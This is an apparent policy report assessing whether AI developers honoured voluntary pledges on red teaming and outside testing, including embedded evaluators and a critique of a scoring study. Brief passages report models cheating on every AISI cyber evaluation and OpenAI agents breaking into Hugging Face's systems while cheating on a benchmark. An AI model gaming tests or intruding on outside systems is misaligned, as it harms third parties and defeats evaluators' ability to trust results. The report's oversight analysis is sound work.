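The pause was defensible because people outside the company had not agreed to bear the risk of its tests, but it also interrupted outside scrutiny in the area where developers' evidence had been strongest. The White House commitments make no exception for periods when testing is unsafe. A company that released a new frontier model during such a pause would have to rely on earlier outside tests or on its own staff, and should say so in the system card.

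The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 and found that it performed significantly better in multi-step attack simulations. AISI's Astra results appeared while the institute was still improving its security. In July, AISI reported that models had cheated in all its cyber capability evaluations, so outside testers now have to protect their results, as well as the public, from the models they test.

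### Embedded evaluators

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer and can study how it trains, tests and uses a model, not only the version it plans to sell. The case for embedding evaluators grew stronger in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo hopes to do such work itself, but the argument is sound, because a test shortly before release cannot prevent harm that a model has already done inside the company.

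On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised "employee-like access". Ten days later, OpenAI published four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles, including time for the company to fix problems before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026).

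Negotiations over publication were harder. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control". As of 5 October, both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication, according to unnamed people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over full reports but said it redacts confidential information.

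#### What Anthropic has delivered

Anthropic first named Accenture, a consulting firm, as an embedded evaluator. It pays Accenture directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. By that standard, Accenture is a poor choice to evaluate Anthropic, however skilled its staff are.

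Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio. The announcement is good evidence that Anthropic has begun to keep its promise, but METR's reports will be better evidence of how much its staff could see.

#### What OpenAI has delivered

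OpenAI named four assessors on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their terms differ considerably.

| Assessor | Task | Time | Important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months | OpenAI approves which staff they may freely talk to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Not stated | Narrower than METR had proposed |
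| Transluce | Review OpenAI's tests of model alignment | Six weeks from early December | May not publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Examine models' internal workings to monitor and correct training | Not stated | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The access goes well beyond what outside testers used to receive. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI's list, which includes source code, training data, checkpoints and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs. But Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce's own access is not comparable to an employee's.

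Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she compared the arrangement to hiring someone who may discuss work only with approved colleagues. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had dismissed, accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's promise. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

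Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) goes further and argues that an independent investigation would give OpenAI less say over its scope. The magazine's parent company is suing OpenAI, but the terms the assessors published support much of the criticism. Mother Jones also describes how little time outsiders had after the Hugging Face attack. Three researchers spent six days on site in total and delegated much of their analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

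The new terms make one important improvement on older contracts by allowing Apollo and Transluce to tell the public when OpenAI's restrictions have affected their conclusions. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI ask it to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee, it needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof before it can publish, and it may say so if OpenAI refuses. Transluce takes no payment and will give its full findings to the committee that oversees safety for the board of OpenAI's parent foundation.

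Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise, and judging by the published terms, he is right. OpenAI presented the programme as support for the White House accord of September 2026. That accord is a weaker promise, and OpenAI may well be keeping it.

Embedded evaluation does not necessarily fulfil the pledges of 2023 and 2024. Much of the planned work is reviewing OpenAI's evidence, which fits the Seoul promise to consider external evaluations better than the promise of external red teaming. The projects are also not timed to particular launches. OpenAI could release a model while Apollo is embedded at the company, and would still need to show that outsiders had red-teamed that model before its release.

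## Comparing companies on the White House pledge

The releases and system cards examined so far come from a handful of developers, so they do not show how all sixteen White House signatories compare. The main evidence on that comparison is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang of Brown University, Kayla Huang of Harvard, and Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani of Stanford. They posted it as a preprint in August 2025 and published a shorter version at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society that year.

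On red teaming, the sixteen companies earned 17 of 48 possible points, or 35%. OpenAI and Anthropic got full marks, and six companies scored zero. These scores measure what companies had published by the end of 2024, which may differ a good deal from what they had done. Several scores also depend on judgements that look inconsistent with each other.

### How the scoring worked

Wang and colleagues divided the eight White House commitments into 30 indicators, which are yes-or-no questions based on excerpts of the White House text. Each commitment has two to seven indicators. They scored sixteen companies on every indicator, for a total of 480 scores. A company got a 1 if its public documents showed that it had done what the indicator describes, and a 0 otherwise.

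The researchers first searched each company's blog posts, technical reports, model cards, policies and safety frameworks. For each company and indicator, they then asked Perplexity, an AI search service, what the company had done since the beginning of 2023 that might fit the indicator. They read the pages it linked to and used the service only to supplement their own search. They stopped collecting documents on 31 December 2024, so the study does not cover the disputed releases of 2025.

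The researchers scored companies only on information the companies had deliberately disclosed. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, partly for fairness, because each company could then control its score by deciding what to publish.

For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at each company's flagship, the model they judged most prominent or most capable. They used the documents on Llama 3.3 for Meta, Granite 3.0 for IBM, and Phi-4 for Microsoft, although Microsoft also sells access to OpenAI's models. They chose flagships because the September 2023 text refers to each company's most advanced model and the July text names several companies' leading models as examples.

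The method does not check whether the pledge covered a company's flagship model. If the threshold in the July text rises with the industry frontier, for example, Inflection's Pi 3.0 was probably below it, and the company's low score would not mean that it broke the pledge.

#### How often the scorers agreed

Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs (75.6%), which Wang and colleagues call substantial agreement. All four then discussed the other 117 pairs until they reached a joint decision.

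An agreement rate of 75.6% is less impressive for yes-or-no questions than it sounds. Slightly more than half of the final scores were 1s, so two people who handed out 1s and 0s at random in those proportions would agree about 50% of the time. The scorers therefore covered about half the distance between chance and perfect agreement:

(75.6 − 50) ÷ (100 − 50) ≈ 0.51

This measure is Cohen's kappa. By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 count as moderate and higher values as substantial. The exact value depends on how many 1s each scorer gave, but is unlikely to be much higher. If the two scorers initially disagreed as often on the red-teaming indicators as on the average indicator, they disagreed on about 12 of the 48 red-teaming scores.

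The researchers attribute many of the disagreements to vague wording in the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish. They also wrote their detailed criteria as disagreements arose. That was a sensible way to apply a vague text, but it meant they settled some of the rules after seeing the evidence.

### The red-teaming scores

Commitment 1 has three indicators:

- **Internal red teaming:** whether the company red-teams its models or systems "in areas including misuse, societal risks, and national security concerns".
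- **External red teaming:** whether the company has a "multi-faceted, specialized, and detailed" red-teaming regime that draws on independent domain experts.
- **Risk coverage:** whether the red teaming gives significant attention to all five areas in the White House text, from biological weapons to bias.

The table shows each company's result, with its overall score on all 30 indicators for comparison.

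| Company | Joined | Internal | External | Risk coverage | Red-teaming score | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 77% |
| Meta | July 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 67% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | Yes | Yes | No | 67% | 50% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | Yes | No | No | 33% | 73% |
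| Amazon | July 2023 | Yes | No | No | 33% | 67% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | No | Yes | No | 33% | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | No | Yes | No | 33% | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | No | Yes | No | 33% | 37% |
| IBM | September 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 53% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 47% or 50% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 37% |
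| Palantir | September 2023 | No | No | No | 0% | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | No | No | No | 0% | 13% |
| **Companies passing** | | **7** | **8** | **2** | **17 of 48 (35%)** | |

A company's overall score is a poor guide to its red-teaming score. IBM has the seventh-highest overall score but no points for red teaming, and Microsoft ranks fourth overall but got one of the three red-teaming points. The three red-teaming indicators make up a tenth of the total. Four others concern watermarks and similar labels for AI-generated sound and images, and the researchers gave all four points to any company whose flagship model produces neither. IBM received these automatic points, and excluding the four indicators would lower its overall score from 53% to 46% (12 of 26 points).

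Red teaming is also one of the industry's lower-scoring commitments. Its average is only one percentage point above the 34.4% average for the reporting of flaws by outsiders, which Wang and colleagues single out as a low-scoring area.

#### Early and late signatories

The companies that signed in July 2023 did much better on red teaming than those that signed later:

| Group | All three indicators | Without risk coverage |
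|---|---|---|
| July 2023 (7 companies) | 12 of 21 (57%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| September 2023 (8 companies) | 5 of 24 (21%) | 5 of 16 (31%) |
| Apple, July 2024 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 2 |
| All 16 | 17 of 48 (35%) | 15 of 32 (47%) |

Scores varied within each group. Inflection signed in July but earned no points, and Nvidia earned two of the September group's five points. The July group also included most of the largest developers of general-purpose models, so the gap between the groups does not by itself show that signing early led companies to test more.

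Leaving out risk coverage raises the average from 35% to 47%, because fourteen of the sixteen companies failed that indicator. There is a good argument for leaving it out for at least some companies, because the September signatories had to consider only the areas relevant to their models. Wang and colleagues took the indicator's wording from the July text and applied it to every company. Adobe therefore lost a point partly for lack of evidence that anyone had tested whether Firefly, its family of image generators, can copy itself.

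The researchers gave full marks for watermarking to a company that makes no images, because the promise did not apply to it, but they gave a zero to a company whose model cannot plausibly copy itself for not showing that it had tested for this. If risk coverage counted only for the seven July signatories, the total would be 17 of 39, or 44%. That figure is a little high, because IBM and Cohere make language models for which most of the five areas are relevant.

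Even for the July signatories, the indicator is stricter than the pledge, which does not require companies to test every model in every area. But the indicator is still reasonable for this group, because if a company cannot point to a self-replication test on any model, it is hard to see what attention it gave to that risk.

### Checking the scores against their justifications

In an appendix to the preprint, Wang and colleagues give a short justification and a source for every score. This gives readers far more to check than most company rankings do. The justifications show that the researchers did not always apply the same standard.

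#### Amazon and Anthropic

The researchers give Amazon no point for external red teaming, saying they found no relevant evidence. But in the row on whether Amazon published the results of adversarial testing, they cite its technical report on its Nova models and write that Amazon reports using "human, automated, internal, and external red teaming mechanisms", though without the results. When scoring external red teaming, they therefore overlooked evidence that they had credited in another row.

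The stated reason for Amazon's score is wrong, but correcting it might not earn Amazon the point. Apple and IBM also mentioned outside red-teamers and still failed, because the researchers thought their descriptions were too thin to count as a detailed regime. The researchers could have rejected Amazon's evidence for the same reason.

Amazon also lost the point for risk coverage, because the researchers found no evidence of tests for self-replication or for the effects of tool use. Meta lost the point for the same two gaps, and Google lost it for tool use alone. For Amazon, the researchers relied on a document about Titan Text Premier, an older model, although they treated Nova as the flagship in other entries.

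Anthropic got the point for coverage. The justification for the score mentions red teaming on national security, trust and safety, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It does not mention self-replication or tool use, the two areas over which Amazon and Meta lost their points. Yet in the body of the paper, Wang and colleagues state that Anthropic's red teaming covered all the areas in the commitment.

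Part of the missing evidence is in the safety evaluations row, where the researchers note that Anthropic published results on whether Claude 3.5 could replicate autonomously. But these were dangerous-capability evaluations, and IBM failed the coverage indicator partly because the researchers decided that its evaluations were not red teaming. By that rule, Anthropic's replication tests should not count either, and the researchers do not mention tool use in that row. Anthropic may have earned the point, but the justification is not enough to establish that.

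#### Adobe and the internal red-teaming indicator

Adobe conducts internal red teaming and penetration testing of Firefly, according to its entry, but it fails the indicator for internal red teaming because it is unclear which risks the testing covered. Apple, IBM and Inflection fail for much the same reason.

The indicator's wording allows this, since it mentions misuse, societal risks and national security. But the label is misleading, because a reader who sees a zero under "internal red-teaming" will naturally conclude that the company's staff did none, and the researchers had found signs that staff at these four companies did. The rule also penalises the same gap twice, because a company that does not specify its risk areas loses both the internal point and the coverage point.

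Other companies passed with little more detail. The researchers justified Amazon's point for internal red-teaming by saying that its staff manually red-team AI systems, including Titan, without naming any risk areas. They justified Microsoft's by saying that its AI Red Team identifies safety and security vulnerabilities in its latest models. The researchers may have had fuller evidence in the underlying documents, but from the reasons they published, it is hard to see why Amazon and Microsoft passed and Apple did not.

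#### A hacker convention as external red teaming

The only reason the researchers give for awarding Cohere and Nvidia the external point is that both took part in the Generative AI Red Teaming Challenge, the public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker convention. Anthropic, Google and Meta also took part, but the researchers cite their other work with outsiders as well.

Outsiders attacked models at the event, so it was external red teaming in the ordinary sense. But it is weak evidence for this indicator, which requires a detailed regime that draws on independent domain experts. The event also took place before Cohere released Command R, the model the researchers used to score the company, so it cannot show that any outsider attacked that model before its release.

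IBM, by contrast, had hired another company to red-team its Granite models, and Inflection had commissioned outside experts. Neither received the point, because they did not explain how the testing worked. Hiring outsiders to attack the flagship model itself is surely closer to what the White House asked for than a few days at a convention the year before. Microsoft did not receive the point either, although the White House had announced it as a participant in the convention event.

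The researchers also departed from their rule against third-party sources when they awarded points for the event. They cited a page by Humane Intelligence, one of the organisers, rather than anything Cohere or Nvidia had published. Companies therefore could not control this part of their score by choosing what to disclose.

#### How much the inconsistencies matter

The evidence in the appendix could support quite different totals. A lenient scorer would give a point wherever the appendix mentions that red teaming took place. Adobe, Apple, IBM and Inflection would then pass on internal red teaming, and Amazon, Apple, IBM and Inflection would pass on external red teaming. A strict scorer would withdraw the points with the weakest justifications, which are the external points for Cohere and Nvidia and the coverage point for Anthropic.

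| Way of counting | Points | Share |
|---|---|---|
| As scored | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Lenient | 25 of 48 | 52% |
| Strict | 14 of 48 | 29% |

OpenAI is at the top on all three counts, and Palantir and Salesforce are at the bottom. The order in between depends much more on which count is used. On the lenient count, Apple, IBM and Inflection would rise from 0% to 67%, level with Google and Meta. A zero for one of these three companies therefore doesn't show on its own that it did less red teaming than Google, and readers would need to check the justification for the score.

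The researchers have not corrected these entries. They revised the preprint on 24 September 2025, according to its version history, but the appendix contains the same justifications for Amazon, Anthropic and Adobe. The conference version omits the appendix and refers readers to the preprint.

The overall average differs between versions. The August preprint gives 52.3%, which matches the scores in its table of indicators. The revised preprint gives 53% in its abstract. The conference version gives 54% in the abstract and 53.3% in the body, but the sixteen company scores in the body average 52.5%. Part of the difference comes from Salesforce, which has 47% in the preprint's table and 50% in the text.

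The conference version gives the average score for the security of model weights as 17% in the abstract and 22.9% in the body. The higher figure is impossible, because the paper also reports that eleven companies scored zero on this commitment and none got full marks. The other five could then have earned at most two of their three points each, or 10 of the 48 available, which is 20.8%. The entries for individual companies support 17%.

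These small errors don't change which companies did well, but they are a reason to cite the average as "about half" and to name the version when quoting a more exact figure.

### What a zero means

Wang and colleagues define a 0 as the failure of their search to find sufficient public documentation. They acknowledge that a company could have kept a promise without publishing any proof. A zero is therefore a statement about evidence, and it is compatible with at least four situations:

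- the company did no testing;
- it tested and published nothing;
- it published something too vague to earn the point;
- it published enough, but the researchers missed or misjudged it.

The justifications show that vagueness was the most common problem. The eleven companies alphabetically from Adobe to Nvidia received 21 zeros for red teaming. The researchers reported finding no relevant evidence for only five of those zeros. For the other sixteen, they found some evidence, such as Apple's statement that it used both internal and external red-teamers, but decided that it was not enough.

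IBM is the clearest example of how misleading a zero can be. It received no points for red teaming, but it did receive the point for reporting the results of adversarial testing because, the researchers write, its technical report "details red-teaming results". IBM therefore did some red teaming, but it didn't show that the testing was broad and detailed enough to earn points.

Asking companies directly also gives different results from reading their documents. In July 2024, a year after the first commitments, Melissa Heikkilä of MIT Technology Review contacted the seven original signatories, and all except Inflection replied. Wang and colleagues write that her article found evidence of progress on red teaming and less on information sharing, reporting by outsiders and public reporting. Companies have an interest in describing themselves favourably to a journalist, so their replies don't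 prove that they tested well. Still, the replies make it less plausible that companies scored low because they did no red teaming.

#### The case for scoring only public evidence

The researchers argue that it is reasonable to score companies on public documents despite these problems, because the companies made their promises publicly and have often spoken in favour of transparency. For each indicator on the security of model weights, the most sensitive subject in the commitments, at least one company had public documents that met it. The researchers infer that other companies could also publish more without harming their security, finances or reputation.

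They concede that some secrecy is legitimate. A company may not want to describe how it would catch a disloyal employee, and it may lack the right to publish information it has shared with a government. These reasons apply less to basic facts about red teaming, such as who did it and for how long.

The method is easier to justify for red teaming than the researchers claim. They write that companies promised to publish information only under commitment 6, but commitment 1 also includes a promise to disclose red-teaming procedures. A company with an in-scope model that published nothing about its procedures broke that part of the pledge, even if it tested the model extensively in private. Cohere's zero for internal red teaming is evidence that readers could not find the promised account of its procedures, though its staff may still have red-teamed Command R.

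#### Where missing evidence is a missing action

The best evidence of broken promises on red teaming comes from an indicator for commitment 6, which is separate from the red-teaming score. It covers whether a company reported the results of the adversarial testing it used to decide whether a model was fit for release. Companies promised to publish these results, so one that published nothing broke its promise, whatever testing it did in private.

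Of the seven July signatories, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI passed this indicator, and Amazon, Google, Inflection and Meta failed. Wang and colleagues found that Amazon, Google and Meta described their methods but not their results. Google's technical report on Gemini, for example, mentions three types of external testing without disclosing what the testers found. Apple, a later signatory, also described its manual and automated red teaming but not the results.

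These companies could still argue that the model was out of scope or that the results were too dangerous to publish. But the second argument does not explain why Anthropic and OpenAI could publish some results and Google could not.

#### What a full score leaves out

Even a score of 100% does not mean that a company tested its model thoroughly. None of the three red-teaming indicators requires testing before release, so a company that red-teamed its model only after launch could get full marks. They also do not measure how long the testers worked, what access they had, what they found or whether the company fixed it. OpenAI's full score means that it published evidence of internal and external testing and satisfied the researchers that it covered the five areas.

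This scoring method rewards companies for describing tests across many areas. A company that spent a year on biological risks and published excellent results would fail on coverage, while one that wrote a sentence about brief tests in each of the five areas might pass. The researchers accept that yes-or-no scores lose information, but they chose them because narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgement and because anyone who prefers a different scheme can build one from the published evidence.

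The scores are also old, and the best system cards published since are more informative. The study is most useful as a record of the first seventeen months after the July pledge, before the arguments over late and missing cards began.

### The researchers' recommendations

Wang and colleagues conclude that the commitments had a basic design flaw, because the White House created no way to monitor what companies did or tell the public about it. They make three recommendations to governments that negotiate future pledges.

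They want commitments to be precise, with a specific goal and a statement of what evidence would show that a company has met it. They point out that the White House never specified "how much internal or external red-teaming is desired." In their own study, two careful people using the same rubric disagreed on almost a quarter of the scores, so it would be unrealistic to expect sixteen companies to interpret the text of the commitments the same way. They suggest putting the details in an appendix to keep the main text readable.

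Precise pledges can become outdated quickly as AI changes. A 2023 pledge that set a number of hours for testing chatbots would have been a poor fit for the AI agents of 2026, which can work on a task for days. Governments could reduce this problem by specifying what evidence a company must publish, such as who tested the model, for how long and with what access, and letting the testers choose the tests.

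The researchers also want commitments to be targeted at particular companies or roles in the supply chain. The sixteen signatories include developers of frontier models and firms that mostly build products on other companies' models, and some of the promises made little sense for the second group. The researchers cite as a better example the White House's 2024 commitments on image-based sexual abuse, in which Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties to reflect the different services they run.

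Pledges targeted to each company would have made the red-teaming scores much less awkward. Adobe could have promised to test its image generator for bias and for sexual images of real people, with no question of whether it also had to test for self-replication. But each company might negotiate for the duties it finds easiest. The researchers also suggest setting duties by role, which reduces this risk because every company with the same role would have to run the same tests.

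Finally, they want commitments to allow **public verification**. For example, a company might publish a report six months after signing that lists what it has done for each commitment, and update it periodically. They would like such reports to show what the company changed because of the pledge, since it may already have been doing some of the work. Their example is a page where Anthropic lists its voluntary commitments and what it has done under each, though they add that the page does not prove that Anthropic meets their standard or the White House's.

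The researchers' findings show why companies' own reports are not enough. Meta claimed credit for sharing information because it had published material about its models, but the promise was to share information beyond what is already public. Salesforce claimed credit for a bug bounty programme without saying that the programme covered its AI systems. Outsiders could dispute both claims only because the companies had explained them. A claim that experts spent a month attacking a model is much harder for outsiders to dispute, and checking it would require the testers to confirm what they did.

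## Comparing companies on the UK practices and the Seoul pledge

Wang and colleagues scored companies only on the White House pledge. Comparing companies on the UK practices and the Seoul commitments requires combining sources that had other aims. In 2023, a group of researchers graded six companies' written policies against the UK government's paper. METR keeps a list of the Seoul signatories that have published a safety framework. Both cover what companies said they would do. The Future of Life Institute, which grades leading AI companies about twice a year, also collects evidence on the tests they ran.

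### The 2023 grades for company policies

Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared six of the October 2023 policies with the UK paper in a rapid review published by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge. They scored Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Inflection.

The researchers counted 42 practices in the UK paper. A policy earned 2 points for each practice it met, 1 for each it perhaps met and 0 for each it did not meet, for a maximum of 84. The scoring team had 15 people, including specialists in AI safety, regulation, forecasting and language model security, and at least two people checked every score. The published percentages correspond roughly to the point totals below.

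| Company | Score | Points out of 84 | Grade | Where it mainly lost points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 82% | 69 | B | Controls and audits of training data |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 63 | C | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Microsoft | 75% | 63 | C | Referred to OpenAI's unfinished scaling policy |
| OpenAI | 74% | 62 | C | No published policy on capability scaling |
| Amazon | 58% | 49 | E | Model reporting and information sharing |
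| Meta | 48% | 40 | F | Security of model weights, monitoring of misuse |

These totals are a poor measure of red teaming. The researchers give the scores for individual practices only in a spreadsheet, and their comments on the six companies never mention red teaming as a strength or a weakness. The UK paper has four groups of practices on evaluations and red teaming. If each group counts as one of the 42 practices, a company could score zero on all four and still get 90% overall.

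The ranking depends much more on capability scaling, the use of risk thresholds set in advance. Only Anthropic had published a policy on this. The UK paper has seven groups of practices on the subject, worth up to 14 points by the same count. Anthropic finished about six points ahead of Google DeepMind and Microsoft, so this one policy could account for its whole lead. The difference between those two companies and OpenAI was one point, too small to mean anything.

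The researchers graded written answers, and some companies lost points because of how they wrote them. Anthropic seems to have thought that the government's question about data concerned only user data, so it did not describe how it audits training data. Amazon's answer was short. Depending on how well it wrote its answers, a company could have scored badly despite having a large red team, or well without having one at all.

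The researchers also applied the UK paper more strictly than the government intended. They called its 42 items best practices that companies "should be following", but the government had offered them only as options, and academics and civil society groups were still only discussing some of them. A low score therefore means that the researchers found fault with a company's policy, but it doesn't show that the company broke a promise.

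All six companies met the practice of conducting research to advance AI safety, but the researchers suspected that the government had worded it too vaguely. MIRI also criticised this part of the government's list. It wanted the wording to allow for safety research showing that a whole line of AI development had to be abandoned.

### Which Seoul signatories published a framework

At Seoul, the companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. By December 2025, according to METR, twelve of the twenty signatories had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had not and treats IBM and Samsung as special cases. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

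| Country | Framework | Special case | No framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | IBM | Inflection AI |
| Canada | Cohere | | |
| China | | | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu AI |
| France | | | Mistral AI |
| South Korea | Naver | Samsung | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42 | | Technology Innovation Institute |
| **Total** | **12** | **2** | **6** |

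METR's December count includes any company that published late, so at most twelve signatories had a framework for severe risks in time for the February summit, and at least six missed the deadline. MiniMax and 01.AI joined only days before the summit, which excuses them for having no framework in February but not for still having none in December.

Nine of the eleven American signatories had a framework by then, compared with three of the nine others. Samsung has a reasonable defence for lacking one, because it may have had no frontier model for a framework to cover. Models small enough to run on a phone are unlikely to match the most advanced ones. Mistral is harder to excuse, since it presents itself as a developer of leading general-purpose models. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) still recorded Mistral and Zhipu (now called Z.ai) as signatories without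 a framework.

### What the frameworks promise about testing

A published framework is good evidence that a company kept its promise to publish one, but weak evidence that it red-teamed its models, because a company can publish a plan and not follow it. The red-teaming promise is also outside the numbered Seoul paragraphs that require a framework, so a framework can satisfy those paragraphs without mentioning red teaming.

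In its March 2025 comparison of frameworks, METR describes three that all include plans for evaluations designed to bring out a model's full capabilities, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment. The three are much vaguer about the role of outsiders. METR writes that they "express intentions to explore" accountability mechanisms, such as oversight by third parties or boards, who would monitor whether the company follows its policy and "potentially assist with evaluations".

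An intention to explore outside help is much weaker than the Seoul promise of external red teaming. A company's claim that it is following its framework therefore doesn't show whether outsiders red-teamed its model.

Some frameworks have since become more specific, mostly about audits. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic's framework with third-party checks on whether the company follows its own procedures and with external reviews of its risk reports. The institute's reviewers found no audit mechanism in Google DeepMind's framework and no advisory, audit or oversight body in xAI's. Such auditors and external reviewers read a company's evidence and can find that a test was missing or badly done, but they do not red-team the model themselves.

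Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, so anyone who cites one as evidence of a promise should give its date. The institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause if their models became too dangerous, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do.

#### Two scorecards about documents

SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in risk management, rates companies' frameworks on how they identify, analyse, treat and govern risk. It treats red teaming as one way to identify risks, alongside literature reviews and threat modelling (working out how someone might use a model to cause harm). A good rating shows that a company has a sound written policy. The Future of Life Institute also grades frameworks. Its reviewers decide the grades, but it uses indicators and some evidence from SaferAI, so agreement between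 the two is not independent confirmation.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, measures how open developers are about their models. Its editions include those of October 2023 and May 2024. A company could score well by fully describing weak tests, so the index is a better guide to the publication promises in the White House text than to red teaming.

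### What the AI Safety Index shows about testing

The summer 2026 edition of the AI Safety Index covers nine companies, seven of which signed the Seoul commitments: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu. Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek did not sign, so their grades have no bearing on whether anyone kept the pledge. The other thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Microsoft, Naver, Samsung and G42, are not in the index.

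The institute's staff gathered public documents up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a survey. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Zhipu answered it. A panel of seven experts then gave each company a letter grade in up to six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. The area that matters here is risk assessment, which has six indicators:

- evaluations of dangerous capabilities;
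- the methods used to bring those capabilities out;
- controlled trials of whether a model helps people cause harm;
- independent review of the company's safety evaluations;
- testing by outsiders before release;
- bounties for people who find flaws.

Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each got a C+ for risk assessment, Meta a D+, xAI a D−, and the other four companies an F. The reviewers gave one grade for the whole area and could weight the indicators as they liked, so no company has a separate grade for red teaming. The grades also depend on results as well as testing. A C means partial assessments, little external input and serious harms that are "mostly controlled". A company could test its model well and still get a low grade because of harm the model caused after release.

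#### Outside testing before release

The evidence the reviewers received is more useful than their grades. The table shows what the institute recorded about outside testing for the seven Seoul signatories.

| Company and model | Outside testers | Access and longest test | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4.7 | UK AISI | Unreleased checkpoints, with the full chain of thought for alignment tests; time not stated | Testers may publish after company review |
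| OpenAI, GPT-5.5 | Apollo Research, FAR.AI, Gray Swan, Irregular, SecureBio, UK AISI, US CAISI | A version not trained to refuse; two to three weeks | OpenAI must approve findings from before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Apollo Research, Dreadnode, Vaultis and possibly others | Relevant safeguards off; two to three weeks | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta, Muse Spark | Apollo Research, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design, HandshakeAI, Irregular, Scale AI, SecureBio | A version not trained to refuse; time not stated | Not stated |
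| xAI, Grok 4.1 | None named | Not stated | Not stated |
| Zhipu, GLM-5 | None commissioned | | |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | No public mention | | |

OpenAI has the best evidence of external red teaming. FAR.AI and Gray Swan searched GPT-5.5 for universal jailbreaks, which is red teaming in the strictest sense. UK AISI also had access to prototypes of OpenAI's safeguards, the design of its monitoring system, its policy on biological content and its monitoring models' chain of thought. The UK government recommended this kind of access in 2023.

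The number of testers is a poor measure of how much testing took place. Meta has the longest list, but it describes its work with Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design and SecureBio as help with threat modelling, designing experiments and interpreting results. Some of that may not have involved attacking Muse Spark. HandshakeAI's tests of whether the model resists jailbreaks are clearer evidence. OpenAI also mentioned METR in its survey answer, but METR chose not to evaluate GPT-5.5 directly, despite having early access, because it lacked capacity.

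Anthropic's list of external testers has become shorter. *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), part of the Future of Life Institute's evidence for the previous edition, shows that both UK AISI and Apollo Research tested an early snapshot for misaligned behaviour. For Opus 4.7, the Future of Life Institute found only UK AISI, which tested cyber capabilities and alignment. Testing by one government institute with access to early checkpoints is still enough to support a claim of external red teaming, but it is not much for a company at the top of the rankings.

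Google named three testers of Gemini 3.1 Pro, none of them a government institute. It presented the three as examples, so UK AISI may also have tested the model. But after the dispute over who had tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google could easily have provided a complete list.

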